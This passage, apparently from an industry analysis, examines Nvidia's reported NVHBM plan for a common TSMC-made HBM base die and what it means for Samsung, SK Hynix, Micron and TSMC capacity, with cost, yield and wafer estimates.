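Samsung made room for an exception two years before the October report. In October 2024, Kim Jae-june, who ran marketing strategy for its memory business, told investors that Samsung would choose foundry partners flexibly to meet customers' requirements for custom HBM (Jo, 2024, *Will Samsung team up with foundry rival TSMC?*). The reported deal covers only NVHBM, which fits that policy.

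When Kim spoke, Samsung's chip business had just reported a quarterly operating profit of 3.86 trillion won, about half of SK Hynix's, and Samsung was behind in HBM. Lee Jong-hwan, an engineering professor at Sangmyung University, told Jo that Samsung would normally want both the memory and the foundry work, but was trying to secure at least one of them. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip division made 106.5 trillion won, more than 27 times as much, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Samsung's earlier weakness therefore can't explain why it would accept TSMC now.

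A better explanation is that nearly all of this money comes from memory, which brought in 140.7 trillion won of the division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue that quarter. Samsung does not publish separate profits for its foundry and chip-design unit, but securities analysts think both are still losing money. 고 (2026), in *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*, puts the profit from memory alone at about 110 trillion won, which would mean the other two lost roughly 3.5 trillion between them. If Samsung turned down NVHBM to protect its foundry, it would risk sales in its most profitable business for the sake of one that loses money.

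The foundry also has plenty of other work. Samsung expects demand for its 8-nanometre and newer processes to exceed capacity. In *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon*, Chen (2026) describes the foundry as taking overflow orders from a market with no capacity left. Its customers include cloud companies and AI chip designers. It also makes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a processor for running AI models. Jinman Han, the head of the foundry, said in March 2026 that orders for this chip had exceeded expectations and that it uses the same 4-nanometre process as the HBM4 base die (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). If TSMC made the NVHBM base dies, Samsung could use more of its 4-nanometre capacity for chips like this one.

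If Samsung sold 10 million NVHBM stacks a year and each base die cost $80, the figure assumed earlier for a 3-nanometre die, TSMC would receive $800 million a year that could have gone to Samsung's foundry. That is $200 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of Samsung's memory revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but about 4% of the revenue of the rest of the chip division, which was 6.4 trillion won ($4.8 billion).

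Samsung's foundry would also lose experience. On its October earnings call, Samsung said the HBM4 base die had reached one of the best yields in the foundry's history, even though mass production had only recently begun. A base die containing a memory controller would be harder to make, and TSMC would gain experience with it before Samsung did. Mirae Asset Securities, cited by Digital Today, expects the supply of base dies to matter more with HBM4E and HBM5, so Samsung could lose more from the exception over time.

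It could also make Samsung's foundry services harder to sell. David Yoffie, a Harvard Business School professor and former Intel director, told Jo that most foundry customers prefer TSMC because it does not compete with them. Those customers may take Nvidia's request as further evidence that TSMC is the safer choice, although Nvidia's order for the Groq chip suggests that it has no general objection to Samsung's factories. AMD is still a major customer for Samsung's in-house approach. The two companies signed a memorandum in March 2026 under which Samsung would be a primary supplier of HBM4 for AMD's MI455X processor, and they agreed to explore working together on foundry services.

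Samsung would also have to run two base-die programmes at once. It plans to start mass production of standard HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half. At about the same time, its engineers would be preparing core dies and assembly for TSMC's base die. Samsung would have a head start on the DRAM, because its HBM4 already uses the 1c process that Nvidia reportedly wants.

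### SK Hynix and a lost advantage

For SK Hynix, a TSMC base die would continue an existing arrangement, and observers already expected it to move to 1c DRAM for HBM4E.

The switch to a newer TSMC process should improve its product. TechPowerUp, as relayed by TrendForce, reported that TSMC's custom HBM4E base die would use N3P, a version of the 3-nanometre process, and run at 0.75 volts instead of the 0.8 volts of the 12-nanometre die. The power that a circuit uses when it switches rises with the square of the voltage:

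(0.75 ÷ 0.80)² ≈ 0.88

The lower voltage alone would therefore cut switching power by about 12% if nothing else changed. Smaller transistors and shorter wires should save more.

SK Hynix reportedly wanted the 3-nanometre process to get ahead of Samsung. It would not have that advantage in NVHBM if all three makers used the same die, but it could still have it in standard HBM4E if it chose the 3-nanometre process there. Its experience with TSMC would help at first, while Samsung and Micron learned to test and stack another company's wafers, but they would probably catch up within a generation.

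A common base die might also have helped SK Hynix in 2026. The company had trouble aligning the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed qualification and pushed full-scale production into the third quarter, according to a TrendForce analysis described in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). With NVHBM, Nvidia would have to fix any timing fault in the controller or the external link, while SK Hynix would remain responsible for faults in its own DRAM.

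SK Hynix would lose some of its influence over design. It told investors in October 2026 that custom HBM would become more important and that it was working closely with major customers on such projects. A supplier that helps design a customer's base die learns early what the customer needs and becomes harder to replace. With NVHBM, Nvidia would do most of the design work itself and give the same design to SK Hynix's rivals.

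### Micron and the value of customisation

Micron reportedly kept its HBM4 base die on a DRAM process to save money. The die was good enough for Micron to start shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in March 2026, according to S&P Global's (2026) summary of remarks by Micron executive Manish Bhatia.

Micron had already chosen TSMC to make the base die for both standard and customised versions of HBM4E, its next generation of memory, according to a company statement quoted in Wccftech's *Micron Ships Industry’s Fastest 11 Gbps HBM4 Modules, Talks TSMC Partnership*. Micron did not name the process. Borecraft's blog post *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E* says the custom versions will use processes up to the 3-nanometre class, but this is thin evidence. Micron also plans to make HBM4E with its 1-gamma DRAM, starting with the standard product in 2027 and adding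 custom versions later. Nvidia's reported requirements therefore match most of what Micron already intended to do.

NVHBM could take away the extra profit that Micron hoped to make from customisation. Micron said it expected HBM4E with customised base dies to earn higher gross margins than the standard version. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describe customising base dies as a further opportunity to set its products apart. A base die that Samsung and SK Hynix also use would not set Micron apart from them, so any higher margin would have to come from better DRAM or assembly, or from Nvidia's willingness to pay more for every maker's NVHBM.

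Micron has less to lose from a common design than Samsung does. In a single generation, Micron would move from a base die made on a DRAM process to the same die as its larger rivals, and it would no longer risk losing Nvidia's orders by designing a slower one itself.

### The makers' best case

The unnamed memory-industry source who spoke to 郑 did not count the base die as part of the memory in an HBM stack. 郑 adds that it would be too simple to say the makers are handing the core of their business to TSMC. On this view, they are giving up a part that most of them had already stopped making themselves, or were about to. They keep the DRAM, the stacking and all of standard HBM.

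The makers would also avoid the cost of designing a leading-edge logic chip for Nvidia. Design work and the masks used to print a chip are fixed costs, so the cost per stack falls as sales rise. If they totaled $150 million and one maker sold 5 million stacks, they would add $30 per stack, about the cost of an HBM4 base die in the earlier example. Three makers with separate designs would each pay the full amount. With NVHBM, Nvidia does the design once and could spread the cost over all the stacks.

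The saving is limited because each maker must keep a design team to produce base dies for standard HBM4E and its other custom products. Nvidia could also charge a licence fee to recover its costs. The memory makers would also lose control over the timing of improvements. If SK Hynix developed DRAM that could run faster than the common controller allowed, it would have to wait for Nvidia's next version before it could sell the extra speed.

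Good assembly will remain valuable under Nvidia's design, because a maker with a higher yield would still get more finished stacks from the same number of common base dies. Thin dies tend to warp during production, and Digital Today cites a finding by Hanwha Investment & Securities that yields for HBM4 are much lower than for HBM3E at all three makers. SK Hynix, however, told investors that its HBM4 yields had exceeded its plan and that it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Both accounts could be true if the original target was low.

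### Market shares, prices and sold-out capacity

Samsung's recovery has left Nvidia with two suppliers of similar size and a smaller third one.

| Maker | Share of HBM revenue, Q1 2026 | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | HBM revenue, Q3 2026 | Forecast share of HBM bits, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | $7.6 billion | 39% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | $8.7 billion | 41% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | – | 20% left for Micron and others |

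The first two columns are Counterpoint Research estimates reported in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The second-quarter shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The investment bank Bernstein estimated the third-quarter revenues from South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company produces HBM, so they are less reliable than reported sales. If Micron's share stayed at 18%, these revenues would put Samsung at about 44% and SK Hynix at 38%. The forecast is by UBS.

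All three companies have sold most or all of what they can make in 2027.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM for 2027 | Sold out at its target price | Volumes and prices agreed with major customers | Most under contract, at sharply higher prices |
| Long-term memory contracts | 10 large customers, with 10 more in talks | 14 customers, covering over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | 26 agreements, worth about $150 billion in future sales |
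| Company's view of supply | Tight into 2028 | Short through 2030 | Tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |

The contracts also commit the buyers. SK Hynix takes deposits and agrees a range within which the price can follow the market (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Micron's agreements oblige customers to pay for the memory even if they do not take it, and those customers have committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits (鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*). Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that contracted sales are, for now, replacing the industry's usual boom and bust.

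Profits are extremely high. SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Micron reported a gross margin of 87% for the quarter that ended in early September, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). (A gross margin leaves out research and administrative costs, so it is always higher than an operating margin.)

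Much of this money comes from ordinary DRAM. Its price rose far faster than HBM prices in the second quarter of 2026, and SK Hynix benefited less than its rivals because it had concentrated on HBM, according to a Counterpoint analysis reported in 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三*. HBM prices are now catching up in contracts for 2027. SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, expects the new terms to significantly narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*), and Micron expects the same.

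TrendForce expects fourth-quarter contract prices to rise by 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and by 15% to 20% for all DRAM including HBM, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. The larger increase with HBM included also suggests stronger HBM prices, though it could instead reflect HBM making up more of what the companies sell.

### The option to sell something else

A memory maker negotiating with Nvidia can compare each offer with what the same factory would earn from conventional DRAM. According to S&P Global's summary of Bhatia's remarks, HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM. A 48-gigabyte stack therefore uses capacity that could produce more than 144 gigabytes of conventional DRAM. To bring in the same revenue, HBM has to sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte, before counting the cost of the base die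 and stacking. When conventional DRAM prices rise by 10%, the lowest HBM price a maker should accept also rises by about 10%.

SK Hynix used this option in 2026. According to TrendForce, it moved some capacity to ordinary server DRAM and low-power DRAM after its HBM4 was delayed. Bernstein estimated that its HBM revenue grew only 11% in the third quarter, while TrendForce estimated that its total DRAM revenue grew 43.4%. Together, these figures imply that its revenue from other DRAM rose by about half. SK Hynix had the most profitable quarter in its history even though it lost ground to Samsung in HBM.

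By the same estimates, SK Hynix now depends much less on HBM. In late 2024, Jo reported that HBM would soon account for nearly 40% of its DRAM sales. Bernstein's $7.6 billion estimate is about 14% of the $55.3 billion in DRAM revenue that TrendForce reported for SK Hynix for the third quarter of 2026. Samsung's share is about 12%. Nvidia is still a very large customer, but threatening to withhold HBM orders would put a smaller part of either company's income at risk than two years earlier.

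The memory makers also have reasons to stay in the HBM market. Micron expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for other DRAM until 2028, so a maker that left would miss that growth and might struggle to return. It would also leave expensive stacking equipment idle. Samsung has other business with Nvidia to consider, including HBM5 and foundry orders, which Jun Young-hyun discussed with Jensen Huang in June 2026. These considerations help explain why Samsung would accept Nvidia's terms despite its strong position. Although it had less to lose by refusing than in 2024, it gives up little by using a TSMC base die for one product.

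### Scarcity and interchangeable suppliers

Standard HBM is already interchangeable, so a common base die would make suppliers easier to replace mainly by narrowing their differences in speed and power. Those differences can benefit a maker with a better product. In September 2026, Samsung's HBM exports were worth about four times as much per unit of weight as SK Hynix's, which Bernstein took as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive. The two companies were exporting different mixes of products, so this does not mean that Samsung's prices were four times as high. With the same base die in every stack, Samsung could charge extra only for better DRAM or assembly.

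Nvidia can use this only if another maker has stacks to spare. A customer can do without one supplier when the others have enough capacity to meet its whole demand:

total capacity ÷ demand ≥ 1 ÷ (1 − the supplier's share of capacity)

UBS forecasts that Samsung and SK Hynix will each have roughly 40% of capacity in 2027. At that share, the right-hand side is about 1.67, so capacity would have to exceed demand by 67% before Nvidia could drop either company entirely. For a supplier with 20%, capacity would have to exceed demand by 25%. As supply recovers, Micron would become replaceable long before its larger rivals, although Nvidia could put pressure on any of them earlier by moving part of an order.

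The market is far from those levels. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. The shortage may be smaller than that suggests, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask several makers for the same stacks. A common base die would make such duplicate requests easier, since any maker's stack would work. Deposits and payment obligations discourage duplicate requests, but only once an order is under contract.

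Customers are also adapting their products to the shortage. SK Hynix explained the move from twelve-die to eight-die stacks as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM. For example, 24 core dies can make two twelve-die stacks or three eight-die stacks. Each stack needs its own base die, so shorter stacks require more base dies for the same amount of DRAM, and a larger share of each stack's cost goes to the foundry.

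The memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because such forecasts support prices and encourage customers to sign early. But they are also spending heavily on new factories, and their advantage will weaken if supply catches up. SK Hynix plans to construct its buildings ahead of schedule but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. This would limit a surplus if its competitors were equally careful.

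If NVHBM production starts in late 2027, the first orders will probably come during the shortage, when the makers can insist on high prices and firm commitments. They could keep some of that advantage in a later surplus by signing multi-year contracts with a minimum price. Micron already has agreements that run to 2031. Nvidia would want a maximum price in return. TrendForce estimates that price caps in long-term contracts already cover about half of all DRAM purchases.

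## Does a common design need a single foundry's process?

According to the October reports, Nvidia wants a 3-nanometre process for the NVHBM base die, wants every memory maker to use it, and wants TSMC to run it. Each choice needs its own justification. For example, a memory controller may need better transistors than a 12-nanometre process offers but still work on a Samsung process.

### Why 3 nanometres instead of 12

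In 2024 TSMC offered 12-nanometre and 5-nanometre base dies for HBM4. By late 2025 L.C. Lu, a TSMC vice president, was highlighting the 12-nanometre process for HBM4 and a 3-nanometre process, N3P, for custom HBM4E, according to TSMC's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI*. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* noted that TSMC gave no news at its European forum that November of the 5-nanometre version, which it had apparently intended for stacks bonded directly to a processor. Nvidia's choice may therefore partly reflect what TSMC was ready to sell.

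TSMC claims that logic processes make base dies 1.5 to 2 times as energy-efficient. Nenni (2025), in *TSMC’s Push for Energy-Efficient AI*, gives the 1.5 for the 12-nanometre die, and TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025) gives the 2 for N3P. Both figures are comparisons with DRAM processes, so the gain from 12 nanometres to 3 is smaller than it first appears:

2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33

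On these figures, a 12-nanometre base die uses about a third more energy than a 3-nanometre one for the same work.

Lower voltage explains a little under half of that difference, since the drop from 0.8 volts at 12 nanometres to 0.75 in N3P cuts switching power by about 12%. The earlier move to 12 nanometres brought a much larger drop in voltage, because HBM3E base dies run at 1.1 volts:

(0.80 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.53

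That step cuts switching power by about 47%. The rest of the 3-nanometre die's advantage over the 12-nanometre one must come from smaller transistors and shorter wires. Nenni reports that each new TSMC generation since 7 nanometres has cut power by about 30%, which would halve the power of ordinary logic between 7 and 3 nanometres. A base die probably gains less because it uses much of its energy to drive wires and TSVs, which shrink far less than transistors.

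Even a modest energy saving could matter beneath a stack of DRAM. Suppose a 3-nanometre version of the external link uses 0.3 picojoules per bit and a 12-nanometre version uses a third more, or 0.4. In Yogananda and Li's thermal model, the hottest core die would reach 82.8 °C with the 3-nanometre link and 85.0 °C with the 12-nanometre one, which is the threshold at which the DRAM must refresh twice as often. TSMC's figures cover the whole base die, and the link alone might improve by less. But NVHBM should carry more data than the stack in the model, which would widen the temperature gap.

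The other argument, made by 陳, is that the older processes used for base dies are not dense enough to fit the controller's logic, so Nvidia needs TSMC's 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre process. A rough calculation suggests that the logic would fit on a 12-nanometre base die. Yogananda and Li's controller takes up 1.79 square millimetres per stack on the processor. If that figure applies to a 3-nanometre-class process, and 12-nanometre logic needs six times the area, the controller would occupy about 11 square millimetres, or 9% of a 120-square-millimetre base die (an assumed but reasonable size). Samsung's estimate of the controller's area is higher, at least 5 square millimetres per stack on a large GPU. This would raise the share to 25% or more, and engineers might struggle to arrange the logic around the TSVs.

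Jeong and colleagues at SK Hynix have considered an older process for a similar die. They put memory controllers in the base die and estimated how much power the added circuits would use on a 12-nanometre process. That process therefore looks feasible for a basic controller, though the die would have less room and run hotter.

The expected product plans fit this reading. TrendForce forecast that Nvidia would first take standard HBM4E with a 12-nanometre base die and pay for a 3-nanometre one only in the customised version. TrendForce also cited an industry insider who told the Chosun Daily that both processes were under consideration for HBM4E, with 3 nanometres likely to dominate. *SK Hynix Shifts to 3nm Process for Its HBM4 Base Die*, by Nomad76, relays an estimate that a 3-nanometre base die would perform 20% to 30% better than a 5-nanometre one. That estimate deserves less weight because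 it came from the same Korea Economic Daily report that expected 3-nanometre base dies in Nvidia's HBM4, and later reports put those at 12 nanometres.

### What carries over to a second foundry

Engineers first use a hardware description language to specify how a controller behaves, such as which request goes next and when a bank needs refreshing. This description does not depend on the foundry. Software then translates it into thousands of small ready-made circuits, called standard cells, from a library for one process. From that step on, the work applies only to that process.

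| Part of the base die | What carries over | What engineers redo |
|---|---|---|
| Controller logic | The logic description and most tests of its behaviour | Choice of cells, placement, wiring and timing checks |
| Memory blocks for queues and buffers | Their capacity and function | The blocks themselves, using the new foundry's memory cells |
| PHY for the external link | The protocol and the electrical targets | Most of the circuits and their layout, then tests on real chips |
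| TSV field | The positions, which must match the core dies | Power wiring and the clearances around each TSV |

The PHY is the hardest part to move because much of it is analogue. A digital circuit only has to settle on a 0 or a 1 before the next clock tick, so it tolerates some variation in its transistors. A PHY has to send and detect small, very fast changes in voltage, and its accuracy depends on how each transistor behaves. Engineers therefore have to adjust or replace its circuits by hand, then manufacture a test chip and measure it.

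Proving an interface circuit in silicon takes a long time even for a specialist. GUC, the Taiwanese chip-design company, sent its N3P version of an HBM4 PHY for manufacture in March 2025 and planned to validate it with memory samples in the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. That is 10 to 12 months, not counting any redesign. Moving between related processes at one foundry is easier. Synopsys' *Industry’s Broadest IP Portfolio for TSMC N3E Achieves First-Pass Silicon Success* presents interface circuits proven on one TSMC 3-nanometre process as "a fast path" to N3P. Synopsys sells these circuits and has reason to make the step sound simple, but the two processes do belong to one family, and Nvidia would have no such shortcut in moving a design from TSMC to Samsung.

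A base die built on a second process could still connect to the same processor, because the two ends of a die-to-die link only have to meet the same voltage and timing limits. Nvidia's customers may well build their XPUs on a newer process than the base die anyway. Nvidia's extra work would be to create a second PHY and prove that it performs as well as the original at full speed.

### Apple's A9

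In 2015, Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9, the iPhone 6s processor, which is far more complicated than an HBM base die. Samsung used its 14-nanometre process and TSMC used its 16-nanometre one. The chip-analysis firm Chipworks measured the Samsung version at 96 square millimetres and the TSMC version at 104.5, about 9% larger. Software ran on both without changes.

Some users found that phones with the Samsung chip ran out of power sooner in demanding tests. Apple replied that battery life in actual use varied by only 2% to 3% between phones, including differences in other components. It dismissed tests that kept the processor fully loaded until the battery ran out, saying that people do not use phones that way.

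The A9 shows that two foundries can make one design in very large numbers and that customers can use the chips interchangeably. It also gives some support to the reported reason for Nvidia's request, that different processes produce uneven performance. Apple's defence would not help Nvidia much, because an AI processor's memory does spend long periods under heavy load. A difference too small for a phone user to notice could use up the thermal margin of a sixteen-die stack.

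Apple chose TSMC alone to make its next processor, the A10. Apple did not publish its reasons, so the choice is only weak evidence that the second version had not been worth the effort.

### Samsung's 4-nanometre process

Of the alternatives to TSMC, Samsung's 4-nanometre process is the most mature. Samsung already uses it for HBM4 base dies that Nvidia has approved, and reportedly for HBM4E base dies that run at 14 gigabits per second per line. Samsung's reported result suggests that a 4-nanometre chip can handle such speeds, although GUC offers its HBM4E PHY, which goes on the processor, only for 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes.

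Nvidia also uses Samsung's 4-nanometre process for the Groq 3 chip. Jinman Han, the head of Samsung's foundry, told The Asia Business Daily that Samsung's engineers had worked on the design with Groq since 2023, before Nvidia became involved. Han said Samsung had wondered whether Nvidia would move the chip to another foundry, and he believed that Nvidia stayed after evaluating its performance. He called the process "by no means inferior". Han was promoting his own business, but Nvidia did keep the order at Samsung. Nvidia may also have stayed to avoid the expense of moving a finished design, since it would have had to rebuild much of the chip for TSMC.

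The available evidence on yield is encouraging but incomplete. When Samsung described its HBM4 base-die yield as one of the best in the foundry's history, it was comparing the die with its own earlier products, and the statement does not show how Samsung compares with TSMC. The Groq chip gives a rough sense of how forgiving a base die is. It measures more than 700 square millimetres, so a wafer holds only about 64 of them, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes 2nm Base Die for HBM5, 1d DRAM HBM5E* (2026). If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none depends on its area:

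yield of small die = (yield of large die)^(small area ÷ large area)

Suppose only 30% of the Groq dies were free of defects. At the same defect rate, about 81% of base dies measuring 120 square millimetres would be free of defects (0.3^(120 ÷ 700)). The 30% is invented, and the formula ignores faults in the TSVs, but the example shows that a foundry does not need an exceptional process to make base dies in quantity.

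For a 4-nanometre version, Nvidia would have to redo the layout, the memory blocks and the PHY. The process would also be roughly a generation older than TSMC's N3P, although process names are not directly comparable between companies. If that version drew more power or ran more slowly, Nvidia would have to lower the common specification or sell two grades of NVHBM, and either would undermine the purpose of a common base die.

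### Samsung's 2-nanometre process and Intel

This may be why Samsung is reportedly considering its 2-nanometre process as the fallback, as 黃 wrote, rather than the 4-nanometre process it already uses. A newer process would have a better chance of matching TSMC's die. Samsung plans to use the 2-nanometre process for HBM5 base dies to improve speed, power efficiency and heat management (Wang, 2026, *Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die*). Sangjun Hwang, Samsung's head of memory development, acknowledged concerns about the cost but told The Asia Business Daily that the move to advanced processes was inevitable.

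Readiness is harder to judge. HBM5 comes after HBM4E, so Samsung might not have a 2-nanometre base die in mass production when the first NVHBM orders arrive. It has announced plans for the HBM5 die but no yield figures for it. Samsung's 2-nanometre process also uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side, whereas TSMC's 3-nanometre process uses FinFETs. Nvidia would therefore have to redesign the PHY for a new type of transistor as well as a new foundry. However, Samsung will have to solve many of the same problems for HBM5, including how to form TSVs in a 2-nanometre base die, so Nvidia would not be paying for all of that work.

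Nvidia's reported preference for TSMC may be limited to NVHBM. *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies* (Wang, 2026) cites a November 2026 report in the Maeil Business Newspaper that Samsung would make HBM base dies for AMD at its second plant in Taylor, Texas, and that the plant would also supply Nvidia. Samsung has not confirmed orders from either company. If the report is accurate, Nvidia was still willing to buy from Samsung's foundry weeks after the story about TSMC.

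Intel is a much more speculative option. 헤럴드경제 reported that SK Hynix was interested in Intel as a way to spread supply and bargain over price, which SK Hynix denied. The report gave no Intel process, start date or yield. The evidence about packaging is stronger. Lee Jae-sik, a vice president at SK Hynix's American subsidiary, said at Hot Chips that the company was comparing Intel's EMIB packaging technology with TSMC's CoWoS. Using EMIB would let Intel mount finished stacks beside a processor without making any part of them.

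The South Korean outlet Business Post, as relayed by TrendForce, suggested that Samsung and Micron might also consider Intel if it could supply SK Hynix with base dies at competitive yields and costs. Intel has not yet shown publicly that it can. Nvidia would need a new layout and PHY for Intel, as it would for Samsung, and would also have to find out how well each memory maker could stack DRAM on Intel's wafers. Samsung has at least stacked DRAM on its own 4-nanometre dies.

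### What a second source would have to cost

Hsiao questions whether a second source is necessarily cheaper, and the fixed cost of moving the design is one good reason for doubt. Suppose Nvidia spends $75 million on a second layout, PHY and set of masks, half the cost assumed earlier for a complete new base die. Suppose also that TSMC's version costs $80, as in the earlier example.

| Dies from the second foundry | Added cost per die | Highest price that saves money |
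|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $15.00 | $65.00 |
| 10 million | $7.50 | $72.50 |
| 20 million | $3.75 | $76.25 |

For Nvidia to break even, the second foundry would have to charge 19% less than TSMC on 5 million dies, or 5% less on 20 million. Testing the second version with three makers' DRAM would add to the cost.

Low yield can also cancel out a low price. A customer that pays by the wafer gets fewer usable dies from a less experienced foundry. If TSMC's yield were 80% and the second foundry's 60%, the second foundry would have to charge 25% less per wafer to match TSMC's cost per good die. Splitting the order would also give each foundry fewer wafers to learn from.

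A more expensive second source can still save money if it makes TSMC lower its price. A 5% discount on 20 million TSMC dies would save $80 million, slightly more than the assumed cost of the second design. But TSMC would have little reason to offer a discount while its capacity is short.

Micron executive Sumit Sadana said in August 2026 that customers would be unlikely to use all three HBM makers for every custom project, because of the time and cost of design and qualification. TrendForce reported his remarks in *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). Micron is not a neutral source, since it could benefit from a market in which each custom product has one or two suppliers. But the time and cost he described are real, and they give Nvidia a reason to avoid using two foundries. With three memory makers, a second foundry would raise the number of base die and DRAM combinations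 to test from three to six.

Nvidia therefore has a good case that using one process is cheaper and faster, at least for the first generation. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Nvidia has not published its design costs and the PHY timetable comes from a different product. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that only TSMC can make the die. 陳 argues that TSMC's process works best with its own packaging and matches the processor's thermal expansion, but Nvidia has already approved HBM4 from Samsung and Micron with base dies that TSMC did not make. These foundries also all use silicon wafers, so their dies should expand by about the same amount.

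TSMC's strongest claim is timing. If Nvidia's engineers have already built the PHY and layout for TSMC's 3-nanometre process and start a Samsung version only after a shortage appears, that version could arrive about a year too late to relieve it. To have a fallback in time, Nvidia would have to pay for the second design before knowing whether it needed one.

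## Can TSMC supply the base dies, and what does relying on it risk?

TSMC already has more demand for advanced chips than it can meet. In July, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described "a very big gap" between the two (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). An analyst on the call assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply, which would mean TSMC was meeting about two-thirds to three-quarters of demand. Wei declined to give a number.

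### Demand for 3-nanometre wafers

Customers tend to forecast more than they will need. Wei said he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and checks on the construction of the data centres that will use its chips.

That estimate still exceeded supply in October, even after TSMC had considered its customers' finances and the power available to data centres, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

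TSMC has an interest in claiming a shortage. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources took the October call as an increasingly explicit assertion of bargaining power. But TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, which would be an expensive mistake if the shortage were only a negotiating tactic.

The 3-nanometre process brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other process, according to its October earnings call. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, accounted for 68% of total revenue and smartphones for 21%. In July, Wei said that CPUs, GPUs and XPUs all use the same kind of leading-edge process, and that TSMC was working with customers to divide the wafers among them. NVHBM base dies would use this kind of process too, so they could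 compete for wafers with the processors they are meant to serve.

### New plants and the timing of NVHBM

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its original target. It has made an exception for the 3-nanometre process and gave these dates in October:

| New 3-nanometre plant | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
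| Tainan, additional plant | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | 2028 |

Focus Taiwan reported in April that TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production. This adds 3-nanometre capacity sooner than a new building would, but leaves less capacity for 5-nanometre customers.

TSMC's supply in 2027 and 2028 may matter more for NVHBM than the 2026 shortage. In 2025, TrendForce forecast that Nvidia would adopt custom HBM4E on TSMC's 3-nanometre process between the second half of 2027 and 2028. On that schedule, small early orders would arrive in 2027, when TSMC expects supply to be tighter than in 2026, and larger orders would follow in 2028, as the new plants increase their output.

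Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but did not rule out a dip before then. If customers cut their AI spending in 2028, TSMC could have room for NVHBM just as production grows. Otherwise, most of the new plants' wafers may already have buyers.

### How many wafers the base dies would need

The number of wafers depends on how many stacks the memory makers finish and how many usable base dies each wafer provides:

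wafers = finished stacks ÷ (dies per wafer × share of good dies × share of good stacks)

The last term matters because a base die is lost when its stack fails during assembly.

Nvidia has not published the area of the NVHBM base die. The core dies largely determine it, and 121 square millimetres, or 11 by 11 millimetres, is a reasonable assumption. A common approximation for a 300-millimetre wafer is:

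dies per wafer ≈ π × 300² ÷ (4 × area) − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × area)

The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For 121 square millimetres, the result is 584 − 61, or roughly 520 dies. If 80% of them work, every stack survives assembly and the makers produce 80 million stacks a year, the calculation is:

80,000,000 ÷ (520 × 0.8) ≈ 192,000 wafers a year, or 16,000 a month

Eighty million stacks would be about half of annual HBM sales at the rate estimated for the third quarter of 2026. Bernstein's revenue estimates for Samsung and SK Hynix imply about $20 billion of HBM sales that quarter if Micron's share stays at 18%. At the reported HBM4 price of about $500 per stack, that is 40 million stacks a quarter, or 160 million a year. It is plausible that NVHBM would reach half of that only if Nvidia uses it in most of its own GPUs. An outside customer that built a million XPUs with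 eight stacks each would need only 8 million.

TSMC does not publish its 3-nanometre output in wafers. An undated article by Smith on the website Aigazine gives 100,000 to 110,000 a month and reports that Nvidia wanted about 160,000. The article is weak evidence, and its figures are inconsistent. It puts the increase at 35,000 wafers, which would bring the total to 145,000 at most.

TSMC's revenue gives a rough check. The company took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarises a January forecast that advanced packaging would provide a low-teens percentage of revenue in 2026, so wafers probably provide about 87%:

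$46.7 billion × 0.87 × 0.33 ≈ $13.4 billion from 3-nanometre wafers

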